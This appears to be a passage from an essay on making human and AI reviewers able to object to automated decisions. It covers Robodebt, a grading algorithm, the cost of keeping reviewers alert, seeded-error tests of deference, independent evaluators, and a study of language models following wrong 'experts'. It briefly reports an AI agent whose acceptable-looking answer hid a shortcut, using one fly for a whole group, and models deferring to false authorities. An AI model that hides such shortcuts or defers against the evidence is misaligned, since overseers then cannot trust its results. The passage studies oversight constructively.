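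Managers can discourage employees from checking a system's output without forbidding it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check. EDPS attributes this partly to performance targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Under those targets, an employee who stopped to investigate a notice would have looked slow.

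People who check AI systems still need formal authority. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust school grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so even advisers who weren't afraid to speak up could only have objected.

EDPS adapts the familiar list of four requirements for effective oversight to cover the frightened claims handler. It replaces self-control with *agency*, the ability to override the system when appropriate, and adds that people have agency only if they don't fear explicit or implicit consequences from their employer. This is the right condition, but it is hard to inspect. A company can easily demonstrate a stop button. To find out whether anyone dares to press it, an inspector would have to look at the appraisals,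 pay and later careers of people who did, much as the court has ordered UnitedHealth to disclose records about its care coordinators.

A legal duty can also give a reviewer a polite excuse for checking. "I have to check this before I sign" is easier to say to a boss than "I think you're wrong". This might help a handler whose manager is merely impatient, but it would help less if the manager wants the letter approved and will hold the delay against the handler.

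### Whether to keep human reviewers

Requiring human review could do harm if reviewers are often unable or afraid to object. Ben Green made this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies. Green concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who approved each decision. Green would make agencies justify the use of an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

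Gaube and colleagues share the concern about an illusion of control, and warn that individual overseers can become scapegoats for designers or organisations. But they try to improve oversight with a template that companies fill in before relying on human overseers. The template covers reporting lines, the overseers' authority and how to escalate a problem. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other.

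The template could miss a frightened overseer, though. Its question about reporting lines is in the part on the work that the AI supports, while the part on the overseers' own organisation covers committees, incident logs and coordination. A company could fill in every box without recording who sets the overseer's pay. A useful addition would be a direct question about who can damage the overseer's career, and whether that person benefits when the output is approved.

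In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people will always have to oversee AI agents, because agents will always fail sometimes. They studied a biology laboratory that was testing such agents. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its answer fell within the accepted range, but it had used a single fly to stand for the whole group. The scientists discovered this only when they examined how the agent had worked.

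An error like this would be awkward to raise with a boss, who could reply that the number is fine. Passi and Singh want employers to give reviewers the authority and resources to match their responsibility. They say employers should specify who can halt an agent, demand a rerun or contest a result, and should count this work as part of the job instead of adding it to a full workload. Otherwise the reviewer becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The recommendation is sensible, but Passi and Singh didn't compare workplaces that do and don't follow it.

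There is a good case for keeping human reviewers despite their faults. Some know things that the system doesn't, as Adam Hart did when he saw his patient's dialysis catheter. In the study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, hotline staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. If the insurer dismissed its claims handler because he raises only half of the errors he notices, it would stop hearing about that half too. Many judges made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm, but a company can limit who may overrule its system and still let reviewers ask someone to recheck a decision.

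Green's objection still matters when a company decides whether to use a system at all. Suppose an AI system would wrongly refuse 40 of every 1,000 customers. If the company assumes that reviewers catch 90% of errors, it will expect four wrong refusals. If they actually stop 28%, as in the invented office, there will be about 29. It is safer to assume that reviewers will approve everything until there is evidence of what share of errors they stop. EDPS recommends a similar presumption where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

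### Why careful review costs more as AI improves

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that better AI makes it more expensive to keep reviewers alert. Their reasoning, summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, is that a reviewer whose AI system rarely fails spends nearly all his effort on work that was already correct, so an employer has to pay him more to keep looking.

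A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the insurer pays the handler a bonus *b* for every letter that turns out to be correct. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the probability that a careful handler notices an error, and *w* the value he puts on the effort of checking one letter. Assume for now that someone corrects every error he notices. Checking raises his chance of a bonus by *e* × *d*, so it is worth his while only if

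*b* ≥ *w* / (*e* × *d*).

The table uses invented numbers, with *w* at 20p and *d* at 80%. Its last column also assumes that he wrongly suspects 5% of correct letters.

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per correct letter | Share of his suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £2.50 | 64% |
| 1% | £25 | 14% |
| 0.1% | £250 | 1.6% |

The insurer would spend most of this money on having the reviewer read letters that were already correct. Social pressure raises the cost further. If he reports only half of the errors he notices and his manager acts on 70% of his reports, the £2.50 in the first row becomes about £7.14, because only 35% of the errors he notices are acted on.

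The last column points to a social problem that extra pay won't solve. When a system is very reliable, even a good reviewer is usually wrong when he objects. He and his manager may both tire of the false alarms, which embarrass him. An employer who wants to hear about the rare real error has to treat mistaken objections as a normal part of checking.

According to Wharton, a company might rationally delay better AI, accept occasional failures or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Wharton also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so reviewers know where to look.

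Planting errors can also give people a reason to check. If the insurer plants an error in one letter in 20 and pays £5 for each one found, a careful check earns the handler 20p on average, however rarely the AI fails. The insurer would have to make planted errors look like real ones and deduct money for false alarms. Even then, £5 won't persuade the handler to contradict a manager who decides whether he keeps his job.

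### Designing one approval process

Suppose the insurer wants to redesign its process for letters that refuse flood claims. The handler now reads the AI's draft, often after his manager has told him what she expects, and he needs her permission to change the outcome. She also sees every override and writes his appraisal.

The first change is to have the handler record his own answer before he sees the AI's draft. He reads the policy and the customer's file, then records "pay", "refuse" or "unsure" and the clause he relied on. The manager keeps her opinion to herself until he has finished. Yan's trial found that answering first protected people from misleading AI advice, although Everett's found no overall benefit. Neither trial tested the effect of a boss's opinion. Since answering first takes longer, the insurer could require it only for large claims and a random sample of the rest.

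The insurer should also set different rules for holding a letter and paying a claim. The handler could hold any letter without permission, because a mistaken hold causes only a short delay. Paying the claim would need a second signature. He would give a reason whether he holds a letter, pays a claim or approves a refusal. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that people justify such decisions in their own words. If only overrides required an explanation, the handler could finish sooner by approving refusals.

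Someone other than the manager should write the handler's appraisal. In Kremer's study, managers paid people less for overriding an AI even when the override was right, which is a reason not to let such a manager decide the handler's bonus. The head of quality would be a reasonable choice to write the appraisal, as long as her own bonus doesn't depend on how quickly letters go out or how many claims the company refuses. But she could make the opposite mistake and reward objections for their own sake, as evaluators in Almog's study rewarded independence from AI.

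Deciding who should see the record of overrides is harder. Almog's workers made worse decisions when an evaluator could see how often they had accepted the AI's answer. Yet people in Cymek's experiments checked more carefully when they expected individual feedback. The insurer could act on both findings by having the quality team tell each handler how many errors he caught and how many correct letters he wrongly questioned. The manager would see only team totals. This wouldn't work in a team of two, where the manager could easily guess who had objected.

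Finally, the handler needs someone to appeal to if the manager rejects his objection. This could be a named claims specialist outside her team, who would have one working day to answer in writing while the letter stays on hold. The duty to answer matters because the seniors in Lee's experiment found it easy to ignore objections that came from an AI system. The handler should also be free to consult a colleague first. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, people who had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded answers wanted to exchange views with other overseers. They had no boss to fear, so they wanted this more to do the job well than to gain courage.

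| Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The manager tells staff that she wants objections | Large effect in a trial with medical students, inferred for offices |
| The handler answers before he sees the AI's draft | Trials with mixed results |
| The handler answers before he hears the manager's view | Inferred |
| The quality team gives individual feedback | Laboratory experiments on monitoring |
| The manager can't see individual overrides | A trial shows that visibility changes decisions, but the remedy is inferred |
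| The handler can hold a letter without permission | Inferred |
| Someone else writes his appraisal | Inferred |
| An outside specialist must answer objections | Inferred, with a staff survey of a similar hospital pathway |

The insurer could test the inferred choices by introducing them in a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing how many planted errors each half stops.

### A seeded-error test that varies the name

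An ordinary seeded-error test measures how many planted mistakes reviewers miss. To measure deference, the tester also has to vary who appears to have drafted or checked the work. The insurer could plant the same wrong clause in many letters and randomly give each letter one of three labels: drafted by the AI system, drafted by the AI system and checked by a colleague of equal rank, or drafted by the AI system and checked by the handler's manager. Correct letters would carry the same labels, so the tester could also count false alarms.

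The planted error should be one that nearly every handler finds when working alone. Then, if handlers report it less often under the manager's name, task difficulty is unlikely to be the reason. For a randomly chosen half of the planted letters, an outside tester would ask for the handler's confidential opinion just before the decision and again afterwards. Comparing the two halves would show whether being asked makes handlers more careful.

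| What happens under the manager's name | Most likely reason |
|---|---|
| Fewer handlers notice the error | They check less because they trust her or leave the work to her |
| As many notice it, but more later say the letter is right | They decide that she knows better |
| As many notice it and still think it wrong, but fewer report it | They are afraid or uncomfortable |

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes recording the time spent on each review, the share of seeded errors detected, and the rates of override and escalation. The insurer should also record the confidential answers, whether the handler opened the policy, and the exact words of any objection. The wording would show whether he told the manager that the clause was wrong or only asked if it was "still current". The tester should also record what the manager did next, because an error she ignores still reaches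 the customer even if the handler reported it.

Testing whether the manager heeds objections requires separate letters, because she has to agree in advance to the use of her name and would recognise a check she never made. The tester could plant errors in letters that carry only the AI's label, without telling her which letters they are. Someone outside the team must intercept all planted letters before they reach customers. Staff should know that tests take place and that nobody will face discipline over the results, or the test will add to the fear it is meant to measure.

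The test needs more letters than a small office can spare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reporting from 60% to 45%, the tester needs about 170 planted letters for each label, or 510 in all. If each handler receives one a week, that takes 17 weeks with 30 handlers and about two years with five. These figures are too low, because one handler's decisions tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of decisions by different people.

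### Checkers outside the hierarchy

A company can also bring in people whose careers don't depend on its managers. In Johnson v. Dunn, the opposing lawyers looked up the citations that three colleagues had let through. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its employees'. It compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

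An Anthropic manager can't deny these evaluators a promotion, and their freedom to publish makes their objections harder to ignore. But they may still come to like the people they work beside, or worry about losing access that Anthropic chose to give them. Unlike bank examiners, they don't have a regulator's legal powers. They also aren't humans in the loop who approve each output, so they are better placed to find out whether a company's own reviewers can object than to catch a particular mistake.

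An AI reviewer may defer to people with impressive titles even though it has no career to protect. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four language models yes-or-no questions and told them how friends, human experts or other language models had supposedly answered. The answers attributed to each group were unanimous and right only half the time.

| Type of question | Followed nine wrong language models | Followed nine wrong experts |
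|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgement | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Some of these mistakes had nothing to do with deference, since the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong without seeing anyone else's answer. Nine wrong friends had about as much influence as nine wrong language models, so the "expert" label accounted for most of the difference. In a second experiment, one human expert and one language model disagreed. The models seldom changed their answers, but when they did on reading questions, they moved towards the expert 91% of the time.

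Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that the models had learned either to treat expertise as strong evidence or to comply with cues about deference. Treating expertise as strong evidence would be reasonable in ordinary life, where experts are right more than half the time, and the models had no information showing that these experts weren't. The four models, which included Grok-3 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, are well behind today's best, so the percentages may not apply to newer systems. As a simple precaution, the insurer can still remove names, job titles and earlier approvals from the letter, the policy and the customer's file before giving them to its AI reviewer. It can then run the seeded-error test on the AI reviewer too, with and without the manager's name.

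The insurer would still need someone to act on the AI reviewer's objections. If the reviewer noticed 80% of errors and reported them all, but the manager acted on only 20% of its reports, it would stop 16% of errors. That is fewer than the 28% stopped by the nervous handler, who keeps half of his objections to himself.
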